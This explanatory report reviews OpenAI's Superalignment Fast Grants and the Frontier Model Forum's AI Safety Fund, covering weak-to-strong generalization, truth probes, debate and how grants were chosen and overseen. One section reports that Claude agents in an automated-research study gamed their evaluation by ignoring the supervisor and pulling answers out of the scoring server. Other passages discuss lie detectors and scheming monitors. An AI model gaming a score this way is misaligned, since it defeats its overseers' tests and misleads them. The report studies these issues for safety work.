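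Other researchers have looked for better ways to handle wrong labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student trains on its own answer when it seems to know the right one, and on the weak label otherwise. On three of OpenAI's language benchmarks, this beat methods that always use the weak labels. Throwing out examples with wrong labels can also help, but the remaining questions may teach the student too little about hard problems. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) addresses this by improving both the labels and the questions, and its method reached a PGR of up to 100% on math with some models. Results elsewhere can probably still improve, since *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that the main existing approaches are not the best possible.

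*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the number of people working on the topic full time at between 2 and 20. Some of the original team have moved on. Izmailov had switched to a team working on reasoning by February 2024. Another of the paper's authors told the writer of the 2025 forum post that they had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

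In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working as AI agents. Two of the researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on the original paper at OpenAI. Each copy of Claude had its own workspace, a forum where it could share findings with the others, and a server that returned the PGR of any method it submitted. The agents had to find better ways to train a four-billion-parameter model under a half-billion-parameter supervisor. Their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, which is similar to the reward modeling that OpenAI had struggled with.

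Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. They did best when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that even these agents scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

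One of the agents' methods estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, combined this with the strong model's own prediction, trained the student on the result, and then repeated the process with the improved student. It scored 0.78. Another method kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of which examples were alike, and scored 0.75.

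The comparison with the human researchers is not quite fair, because the agents could submit as many methods as they liked and adapt them to the test. The results on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math problems. It did less well on coding, at 0.47, though this was twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse.

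The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the researchers had trouble supervising the agents, and the study itself was about how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors.

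The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using the company's regular training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the agents' best method. They attributed the small gain to the simple way they had asked the model to choose between answers. The agents' success on small models has not yet solved the problem OpenAI ran into with ChatGPT's preference data.

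### A convenient topic for outside researchers

Weak-to-strong generalization was a sensible topic to put first in a program meant to attract newcomers. Burns told researchers that it needed little computing power and was closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment work Burns knew of. When OpenAI announced the paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, it released code for the experiments and invited researchers to apply for grants. A university lab without access to a frontier model could start with two small public models and a few datasets, and use PGR to judge whether a new method was any good.

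Outsiders had a harder time checking the most important parts of the research. The confidence loss had its biggest effect on models the size of GPT-4, which university labs could not train, and the reward modeling data belonged to OpenAI. Outsiders could still do useful work on theory and new methods.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to like the topic. Burns and colleagues pointed out that if a much weaker model could align GPT-4 without human involvement, alignment would become simpler and cheaper. They presented such practical usefulness as a check that the research was on the right track, but warned that alignment researchers often give it too much weight.

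The features that made the topic easy for newcomers also made it easy to automate. The agents cost $18,000, not counting the salaries of the people who built the system. That is about a tenth of the average Fast Grant, if OpenAI really made 50 awards. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from thinking of methods to designing good tests of them. If they are right, a funder choosing projects now should care less about raising PGR on the original tasks and more about building experiments that better resemble the real problem, for instance with supervisors whose mistakes are easy to imitate.

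## What did the Fast Grants pay for in interpretability, oversight and other areas?

Besides weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight, OpenAI listed several smaller topics for the grants, including honesty, chain-of-thought faithfulness and adversarial robustness. A model is honest if it does not tell people things it internally represents as false. Its chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before answering, is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. A model is adversarially robust if it keeps behaving well on inputs designed to make it misbehave.

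University announcements and paper acknowledgments point to at least six grants. Five went to people at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford, the University of Virginia and EleutherAI, and another supported a paper by researchers at MIT and Northwestern.

### Probes and the AI lie detector

As a language model reads text, it converts the text into long lists of numbers (activations) and recalculates them in layer after layer until it predicts the next word. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers will mean. One of the simplest ways to find out is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations alone. To build a probe for truth, they would:

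1. give the model many statements that they know to be true or false;
2. record the model's activations at one layer for each statement;
3. train the probe to tell the two groups apart;
4. test it on new statements, ideally about different subjects.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

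Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%. Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, not the language model.

OpenAI asked whether interpretability could lead to an "AI lie detector." A probe might serve as one by running alongside the model and warning people when the model asserted something that its activations marked as false. Suppose a superhuman model wrote a million lines of code with a hidden flaw and told its user that the code was safe. The user could not find the flaw, but the detector might still flag the claim as false by drawing on the model's own knowledge of the flaw.

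This could go wrong in several ways. A false statement isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may be mistaken or writing fiction. A probe trained on statements that people can check may learn to track what people believe instead of what is true, the same ambiguity that affects weak supervision. Researchers can test a lie detector only on cases where they know whether the model is lying. They can instruct a model to lie, but its activations might look different when it lies without instructions. Researchers were evidently still working out how to tell whether such a detector works when *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) came out, almost two years after OpenAI's call.

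### A chatbot's picture of its user

One interpretability grant went to Kenneth Li at Harvard, who had already worked on getting language models to answer truthfully in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). The US National Science Foundation partly funded that paper, and its acknowledgments thank Collin Burns, whom OpenAI later credited on the Fast Grants announcement.

The paper that credits Li's grant, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), is about what a chatbot assumes about its user. The researchers had a language model write conversations with users of a stated gender, age, education level or socioeconomic status. They trained probes to recover these facts from the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They then built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings live beside the chat, with buttons that let users change them.

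A probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model might never use it. The buttons gave better evidence, because users could change how the chatbot represented them and see whether its answers changed. One participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day one. Three participants found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Nearly half of the participants noticed some kind of bias. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a single example is weak evidence, and the participants were a small group from a highly educated pool.

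Participants liked the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, their wish to see the chatbot's picture of them averaged 6.1, and their wish to use the buttons averaged 6.0. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the picture's accuracy. Some trusted the chatbot less after seeing it stereotype them, which is probably the more useful reaction for safety.

The project showed that probes can run live in a chatbot and that people without technical training can understand them. It is still far from a lie detector, because the researchers knew the right answer for every training conversation, having specified the user themselves, and nobody would have such labels for lies about superhuman work. Even with labels, the probes didn't always work. When the researchers tried to include non-binary gender, the model seemed to confuse gender identity with sexuality, and they left the category out of the finished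 dashboard.

### AI help for human judges

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. The simplest version is AI critique. A person who cannot read a million lines of code can ask a second AI system to look for problems. If the critic points to one line and explains that it sends passwords to a stranger, the person only has to check that line. OpenAI's own researchers tried this on ordinary programming mistakes in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), and in the acknowledgments they thanked Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment." But a critic can miss a flaw or raise a false alarm, and a person who can't read the code will have trouble telling a careful critic from a careless one.

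Debate is meant to help with this. Two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a less capable judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The researchers who proposed debate hoped that both systems would tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, that is, whenever neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. That depends on whether lies are easier to refute than to tell. If a false claim takes one sentence and the refutation takes ten pages, a judge with limited patience may side with the system that lied.

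Researchers test debate on questions with known answers, so that they can tell whether the judge is right. They put the judge at a disadvantage and measure how much debate raises the judge's accuracy. In some of the tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), for example, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) builds on such experiments with a general framework for comparing debate with other methods.

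The results so far are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to these topics, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so it provides no real evidence of this.

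As the title says, weaker AI models did not correct themselves when they acted as judges. That is discouraging for automated judging, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found debate more useful to AI judges in a different setup, where the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and decides how much to reward the answer in training. The same paper cites an earlier experiment by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. That decline matters more than debate's lead because superalignment is about very large gaps.

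None of the six known grants led to a paper on debate or AI critique. The closest is an EleutherAI project on how to spend a budget for human feedback. Its researchers count the project as scalable oversight under a broad definition.

### How to spend a labeling budget

The Fast Grants helped fund *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which studied how to divide a fixed budget between a weak supervisor's labels and a smaller number of good labels from experts. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the cloud company CoreWeave also funded the study. In the original *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* experiments, the strong student trained only on a weak supervisor's labels, but in practice a company could also pay experts for some.

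They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at 10 cents. These prices are fictional, since the labels they had in mind, such as an expert's verdict on whether complicated code is secure, would cost far more. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the weak labels. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. They also tried adding two labeled examples to each prompt to make the task clearer.

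| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, a mixture worked best on a medium one, and buying only correct labels worked best on a large one. At $257, nine in ten labels were weak, but the correct ones took about half of the money because each cost ten times as much.

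According to the paper's abstract, the prompt improved accuracy by up to five percentage points. The gain reached five points only at the $65 budget and was between zero and three points at the others. OpenAI's confidence loss did not help at any budget, which fits EleutherAI's earlier experiments with models of about this size.

The most important result for superalignment is that correct labels worked better on a larger model. On a broad test of knowledge, even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the eight-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they brought out most of the knowledge of a model almost nine times as large. GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 92% accuracy after ten examples, though Mallen and Belrose warned that OpenAI's other training may have made this test especially easy for it. If the pattern holds, people supervising very capable models should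 focus on producing a few labels they are sure of.

That advice works only if someone can produce a correct label at some price. This is plausible for code that a large team of experts could check in a month. If no group of people could judge the work, supervisors would have only weak labels, as in the case OpenAI studied.

### When a student corrects its teacher

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) offered an alternative to the misfit theory of why student models outperform their teachers. The paper credits a Fast Grant, but neither of their universities, MIT and Northwestern, is among the 13 institutions in OpenAI's 2024 tax return. OpenAI may have paid a student directly or paid the grant in another year.

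Their teacher was a crude rule for sorting movie reviews. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible," negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A fan of horror films might call a monster horrible in a glowing review, which the rule would mislabel. But it would label many similar reviews correctly. A student that gives similar reviews the same answer cannot copy the teacher's mistake without also mislabeling many of the others, so training pushes it toward correcting the mistake.

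Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a limit on the student's error. In the simplest case, where the student always gives an example and its close neighbors the same answer and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + teacher's error × (1 − 1.5c)

The number c measures how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the mislabeled ones. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large group that contains half of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among at least 40% of the mislabeled ones. The theorem needs this only for groups that the student's pattern of right and wrong answers could produce. Disagreement with the labels counts against the student here, because the student might be rejecting correct labels.

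For negative reviews containing at least one of the two words, the researchers measured c at about 0.85. The teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student disagreed with it 12% of the time, so the formula limits the student's error to about 9%. A sharper version in the paper lowers the limit to 5%, and the student's actual error was 4%. For positive reviews, c was only about 0.5 and the limit was 37%. This was higher than the teacher's error of 33%, so the formula did not guarantee an improvement, and the student's error was 35%.

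The student also learned to classify reviews that the teacher had not labeled. It got 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, which is much better than guessing.

It is impressive that the theory distinguished the two cases, but this was one small test with a two-word rule as the teacher. The researchers could measure c only because they knew which of the teacher's labels were wrong. Supervisors of a superhuman system would not know this, so they could not use the theorem to certify that the system had corrected their mistakes. They would have to assume that c was high because it had been high on easier tasks.

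Other theorists have built on the idea. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extends the framework to ask which data helps, and points to examples containing both an easy pattern that the teacher can recognize and a harder one that only the student can learn from. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still cites Lang and colleagues' paper. But the field has not settled on their explanation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, says theorists are still working on the question of when a student beats its teacher.

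### Robustness and governance

Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers, and that extending it further into the answer often makes models more robust. The work fits OpenAI's robustness category. It appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Later research on the safety of reasoning models cites it, including *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026).

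It is unclear which research area the Stanford grant was meant to support. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers unsolved technical questions that matter for governing AI, a subject OpenAI did not name in its call. One coauthor, identified in the acknowledgments only as "RS," credits an OpenAI Superalignment grant and Stanford Data Science. The initials fit Rylan Schaeffer. The acknowledgment suggests that grantees could spend some of their time on subjects outside OpenAI's list. It doesn't show that OpenAI chose to fund governance research, because a student may contribute to several papers during a fellowship and this paper had many coauthors with other funders.

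### Safety research that also improves models

Yu Meng's $200,000 project at the University of Virginia was about how models can learn from imperfect supervision, the same general problem that the EleutherAI and MIT researchers studied. In announcing the grant, the university described the program as helping to build superhuman AI systems, whereas OpenAI had described it as helping to make such systems safe.

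A press office may simply have been careless, but its description was not absurd. A method that gets good performance out of flawed labels would help a company both align a superhuman model and build a better model for summarizing contracts. Mallen and Belrose came close to saying this when they asked, "How can you reduce the cost of eliciting a capability from a model?" Lang and colleagues introduced their subject as a way to learn from cheap labels and noted its success in fields such as health care. The Harvard dashboard might also attract customers, since participants were more willing to use it than an ordinary chat window.

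This overlap is arguably an advantage, because a safety technique only helps if developers use it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) explains that developers are more likely to adopt a technique with a low "safety tax," meaning that it is easy to add and does little harm to a model's general abilities. A technique that also makes the model more useful has a negative tax, so companies would adopt it without any law or pledge.

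The opposing argument is that companies already have plenty of reason to pay for research that improves their products. If OpenAI would have done the work anyway, the grant added little to safety. It might even have brought dangerous systems closer by removing an obstacle to their development.

Which argument is stronger depends on the project, and particularly on how reliable its method has to be. A company can profit from a model that sorts documents correctly 90% of the time, but supervisors worried about a deceptive model need to catch the rare case in which it hides something important, and higher average accuracy may not help with that. Mallen and Belrose acknowledged that they had not studied how to get answers that were more than 99% accurate, because their benchmarks contained too many errors to measure it. Lang and colleagues measured average error on movie reviews. Both projects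 could contribute to safety, but their measurements are closer to what a commercial developer needs. The Princeton work on robustness and the Harvard work on hidden assumptions have a clearer safety purpose, because the researchers looked for failures that ordinary use can conceal.

### How far the known projects represent the rest

If the University of Virginia's figure of 50 awards is right, the six known grants are about an eighth of the total. None of them is at Carnegie Mellon or Berkeley, which received the two largest payments listed in OpenAI's tax return. OpenAI expected every winner to make results public, so there are probably many more papers. But they are hard to find, partly because grantees use different names for the program. Li's paper credits "Superalignment Fast Grants from OpenAI," while the governance paper mentions "an OpenAI Superalignment grant," so a search for either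 phrase would miss the other paper.

The known papers also probably came from people who were already well into their research. OpenAI was due to announce its decisions by 17 March 2024, and Lang and colleagues published their paper that May. The Harvard researchers recorded looking up the software for their dashboard on 15 and 16 March, so they had probably begun building it before they heard from OpenAI. The grants may have helped the researchers finish these papers or do more afterward, but are very unlikely to have prompted the work. The money is more likely to have made the EleutherAI project possible. Mallen and Belrose tested a version of GPT-4o mini from July 2024, so they ran at least some of their experiments after OpenAI had planned to pay most winners. They also thanked Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on OpenAI's original experiments, for early feedback.

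Three of the six projects were about learning from imperfect labels, the topic OpenAI had put first. The sample can't establish what share of the money went there, because finding a few more projects could easily change the proportion, and theory and small experiments are quicker to publish than studies with human judges. The projects do show that OpenAI funded at least one person who already worked in the field and some research beyond its list of topics. Grantees also published results unflattering to the company, such as EleutherAI's finding that the confidence loss did not help.

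## How did the AI Safety Fund choose and oversee its projects?

When the Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, it promised a call for proposals within a few months. The Fund gave its first grants by invitation and did not open a competition until November 2024, a much slower timetable than OpenAI's for the Fast Grants. But the Fund told applicants more than OpenAI did about how it would judge them, and the Forum later published a list of competition winners and their project titles.

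### The invited first round

Meridian, the nonprofit running the Fund, announced the first round in April 2024. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian explained that the money would go to "solicited grantees," researchers the Fund had approached itself. Everyone else could only fill in a form to register interest in later rounds. The grantees would develop new ways of evaluating what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, including red teaming and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

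Invitations made some sense for this work because few people can write good test questions about growing dangerous viruses, and a fund that already knows who they are can save months by asking them directly. But funders tend to invite people they have heard of, and outsiders can't tell who else they considered. OpenAI's selection was also secretive, but at least anyone could apply.

Meridian planned to name the recipients in July 2024, and the Fund published an update on its grantmaking that November. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described two of the projects. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had built a test of how well AI models can solve practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights, a company, had written about a thousand prompts for testing whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon. The Forum did not say which round funded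 them, but both groups had finished before any winners of the open competition were announced, so their grants almost certainly came from the first round.

### What applicants could propose

The AI Safety Fund issued three requests for proposals (RFPs) at the end of 2024. Its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity came out on the same day, and its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which also covered synthetic media, followed four weeks later. Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply to any of them.

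| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | AI agents and synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 November 2024 | 18 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Deadline | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Budget per project | $350,000 to $600,000 | $350,000 to $600,000 | Up to $500,000 |
| Maximum length | One year | One year | One year |
| What projects had to study | Frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools | Frontier models and their deployed versions | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

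Most of the biosecurity topics concerned whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers could test whether models could identify where laboratories store dangerous pathogens, or get better results from biodesign tools, which are specialized programs for designing biological molecules and organisms. They could also test whether a model could hide a weapons project by dealing with outside laboratories on someone's behalf.

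The Fund was also interested in two defenses. The first was unlearning, or removing hazardous knowledge from a model. The Fund acknowledged that existing unlearning methods usually fail if users write clever prompts or train the model further. The second was building safeguards that survive tampering into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

In cybersecurity, the Fund wanted tests of whether models could find and exploit new software flaws, automate complex attacks, or trick people with phishing messages. It also wanted uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with AI assistance to people doing the same task without it. Participants in these studies had to be representative of the relevant backgrounds and skills, and researchers had to include robust comparison groups, such as people with internet access, other software tools, or an expert coach.

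The choice of comparison group can change how much a chatbot appears to help. Suppose 30% of novices with a chatbot break into a test network, compared with 28% of those with ordinary internet access and 10% of those with no help at all. The chatbot triples the success rate relative to no help, but adds only two percentage points relative to internet access.

The December call was broader. Researchers could work on cryptographic identities for AI agents, ways to detect strange behavior by an agent or tampering with it, or scalable oversight. They could also study how well watermarks and similar labels on AI-generated content resist attempts to remove or forge them.

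Both programs listed scalable oversight as a topic. Otherwise, OpenAI focused on future superhuman systems, while the Fund focused mostly on the harm people could do with models already on sale and on keeping track of the agents companies were starting to use.

### How the Fund judged proposals

The Fund gave its evaluators eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, plans for peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity, and open access to the results. It did not tell applicants how much each counted. The equity criterion required applicants to explain how their project would advance diversity in the research community. For peer review, they had to show how they would get feedback from other researchers and how the wider field would check their findings.

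The AI Safety Fund gave more weight to experience than the Fast Grants did. Applicants had to list their degrees, publications and past projects, and evaluators considered the team's record in AI safety and in the subject of the call. People without a record could still win with a particularly well-planned project, and the Fund suggested that they find expert advisers. This is less welcoming than OpenAI's policy of requiring no experience in alignment, but the subject probably justifies it. A beginner who collects detailed information about pathogens could do much more harm than one who wastes some money on a bad paper about weak-to-strong generalization.

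The ethics criterion made at least one of the suggested topics harder to study, because researchers could not mislead outside laboratories without their informed consent. The natural way to test whether a model can get a suspicious order past a laboratory is to place one without warning, since staff who know about a test will probably look more carefully than usual. The Fund evidently accepted less realistic tests to avoid deceiving people about dangerous biological work.

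The Fund also gave applicants suggested reading, which shows what its staff had in mind. Several items came from its own backers, including Anthropic's work on scalable oversight and OpenAI's study of AI-assisted biological threats. Applicants might reasonably conclude that similar work would do well. But the biosecurity list also included an article from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that criticizes the kind of research the Fund mainly paid for, recommending risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools.

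### What the rule on deployed models excludes

Meridian said in April 2024 that the Fund would pay only for research on "deployed versions" of the most advanced general-purpose models. The cybersecurity and agents calls had much the same rule. They also linked to the Forum's newer definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

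Unlike the Forum's founding definition, this definition covers models already on the market. For example, if the best model that has been out for a year scores 70 on the relevant tests, a newer model that scores 75 counts as a frontier model, even if a rival scores 90. Researchers could therefore study any of several recent models, not just the current best.

Unreleased models were the clearest exclusion. A grantee could not use the money to study a model during training or to test it in the weeks before launch. Versions that companies keep to themselves were presumably excluded too, such as a model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testing such a version can give a better picture of what the model is able to do. The Fund did not define "deployed" in the calls, so it is unclear whether a model used only by a company's own staff would count.

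The rule also excludes research that uses small models as stand-ins for more capable ones. Much of the known work from the Fast Grants does this, including EleutherAI's study of labeling budgets and Lang and colleagues' test on movie reviews. Neither project would have fit the Fund's calls for proposals on cybersecurity or agents.

The exclusion of unreleased models is a significant gap because the companies had promised the White House independent testing before release, and the Fund's grants could not directly pay for it. A grantee studying a deployed model would discover any danger only after the public had access to it.

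But the rule also has practical advantages. Anyone can buy access to a deployed model, so researchers do not need a company's cooperation, and a company cannot quietly stop a project by withholding an unreleased model. Benchmarks developed on today's models can also be used to test new ones before release. SecureBio made its virology test available to safety teams, regulators and academics, so a company could run it on a model it had not yet launched. The rule therefore does little to hinder work on benchmarks, but it is a bigger obstacle to research on how training makes a model dangerous.

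The Fund's biosecurity call was more flexible and covered biodesign tools, which are not general-purpose models. Research on unlearning and tamper resistance requires changing a model's weights. The companies behind the Fund do not release the weights of their leading models, so anyone working on these topics would have had to use an open-weight model.

### Eleven winners from more than 100 proposals

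The Forum announced the results on 11 December 2025, more than ten months after the last deadline. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, shared more than $5 million. At most 11% of proposals succeeded, and the average grant was more than $454,000.

The University of Virginia reports that OpenAI accepted 1.9% of proposals and that its grants averaged about $200,000. The Fund set narrower topics and asked for milestones, security protocols and a plan for peer review, which must have put off many people who would have filled in OpenAI's short form. Its higher acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that it had lower standards.

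| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Biology | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biology | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI systems that design experiments |
| Biology | SecureBio | Testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
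| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Comparing people's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS," presumably industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming (secretly pursuing unapproved goals) without access to a model's internal computations |
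| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate behavior in groups of AI agents |
| General | FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |

The Forum did not sort the projects by subject, so this grouping is approximate and based on their titles. SecureBio's project and the one at Illinois could equally belong under AI agents. None of the titles mentions watermarks or synthetic media, although the Fund had invited proposals on them. The Fund had hoped to support eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity alone, but by this grouping it chose about seven. It may have received fewer strong proposals than it expected, or chosen to hold some money back.

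Four of the 11 recipients are universities, and the rest are companies and nonprofit research groups. The known recipients of the Fast Grants were mostly at universities. The one-year limit probably contributed to this difference. A professor may need months to recruit a doctoral student, who then stays for several years, while an organization that already has staff can start at once.

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had already received money in the first round, when the Fund approached them without a competition. A group that has delivered a useful benchmark is a sensible choice for another grant, and few groups have. But the earlier grants gave these two an advantage over other applicants, because the Fund already knew their work. Nemesys won its second grant for a subject far from bacteria, which suggests that the Fund valued its skill in building tests as much as its knowledge of biology.

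The slow schedule was a weakness in a program about the newest models. Applicants wrote their proposals in the winter of 2024–25. If they started work when the Forum announced the grants and took the full year, they would finish around the end of 2026, nearly two years after they had designed the research. By then, the models they had planned to study might no longer meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model. Researchers can easily rerun a benchmark on newer models, but repeating an uplift study is much harder because they have to recruit new participants.

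### Safeguards against company influence

The Fund's main protection was that Meridian ran it, rather than the companies or the Forum. Meridian was a nonprofit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, often by helping opposing groups reach agreement. It had no obvious commercial interest in AI, but it was not an AI research organization, so it needed technical advice to judge the proposals.

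Some of that advice could come from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum planned an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in grantmaking. It did not specify how many seats the companies would have, whether their experts would come from the Fund's backers, or whether the committee would help choose projects. Company experts have an interest in which tests get funded, but they also know a great deal about how to test their models, and the committee would have lost that knowledge by excluding them.

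The pages of the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls have a leftover header from May 2024 that refers to draft terms of reference for what appears to be a technical review. Meridian was therefore probably drafting rules for technical reviewers six months before the open calls.

Applicants also had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign a standard grant agreement. The Fund linked to both documents in the calls, so researchers could check the terms before writing a proposal. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated its agreements case by case. The Fund did not say in the calls what counted as a conflict or whether the policy also applied to reviewers. It also did not say there whether companies could see results early or ask for changes before publication, which are among the most important terms for a researcher's independence.

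In all three calls, the Fund promised that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. This may have encouraged some critics to apply, but criticism could still count against an applicant in a close decision, and nobody could detect this without seeing the rejected proposals. The promise also covers only the award of the money, whereas a company has more reason to interfere later, when a grantee finds something embarrassing about its model.

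Meridian intended to publish the results of the first round on the Fund's website. In the open calls, the Fund preferred open-source licenses but allowed researchers to limit access if publication could cause harm or violate someone's privacy. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum was still withholding Nemesys's bacterial prompts and the related papers until an information hazard review, which checks whether publishing something would help people do harm. Such a review is sensible for a thousand prompts about biological weapons, but the Forum did not say who would conduct it. That matters because the review also gives whoever conducts it a legitimate reason to delay a paper.

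The Forum was clearer about a separate laboratory study that it is funding with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the study's results first, and its review determines whether and when they are released.

### The handover to the Forum

Meridian stopped running the Fund because Meridian itself ran out of money. The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it would close, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a shrinking supply of projects and the funding environment for American nonprofits. It laid off most of its staff, planned to finish by the end of September, and looked for other organizations to take over its work. There is no sign that the companies pushed Meridian out.

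The timing was still unfortunate, because applications for the second round had closed in January and the Fund had not yet announced any winners. In a notice on its website, the Fund said that the Forum would take over and announce the results. It cited the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage, along with the Forum's ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. Until then, the Fund had advertised its distance from those developers.

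It is therefore unclear who chose the 11 winners. In its December announcement, the Frontier Model Forum credited "a rigorous review process" but did not identify the reviewers or explain how far Meridian had got. If Meridian's evaluators had already ranked the proposals, the Forum may have done little more than approve the funding. Otherwise, the Forum, which is the companies' industry body, may have picked the projects itself.

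Independent administration is the only safeguard that definitely ended. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page on the Fund described it as "administered independently by Meridian Prime," another name for Meridian. On the current page, the Forum says that it manages the Fund directly. The Forum still describes the Fund's purpose as supporting independent research and continues to name recipients. Neither the current page nor the December announcement mentions the advisory committee, the conflict-of-interest policy or the promise to critics, though all three may still be in place. The grant agreement is the safeguard most likely to remain, at least for the second round, because the winners confirmed in their applications that they could sign it.

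The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. It has not said how much is left. The Fund started with a little over $10 million and spent a little over $5 million on the second round, so the first round, any running costs paid from the Fund, and the remaining money add up to roughly $5 million.

The Forum has also not said whether it will hold another open competition. It used to invite researchers on its web page to register their interest in future rounds, but the current page has no such invitation. The Fund could easily award grants for small, urgent projects by approaching particular people, as it did in 2024. In August 2026 the Forum still listed only two rounds of grants, with no awards from 2026.

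## What did research backed by the AI Safety Fund find?

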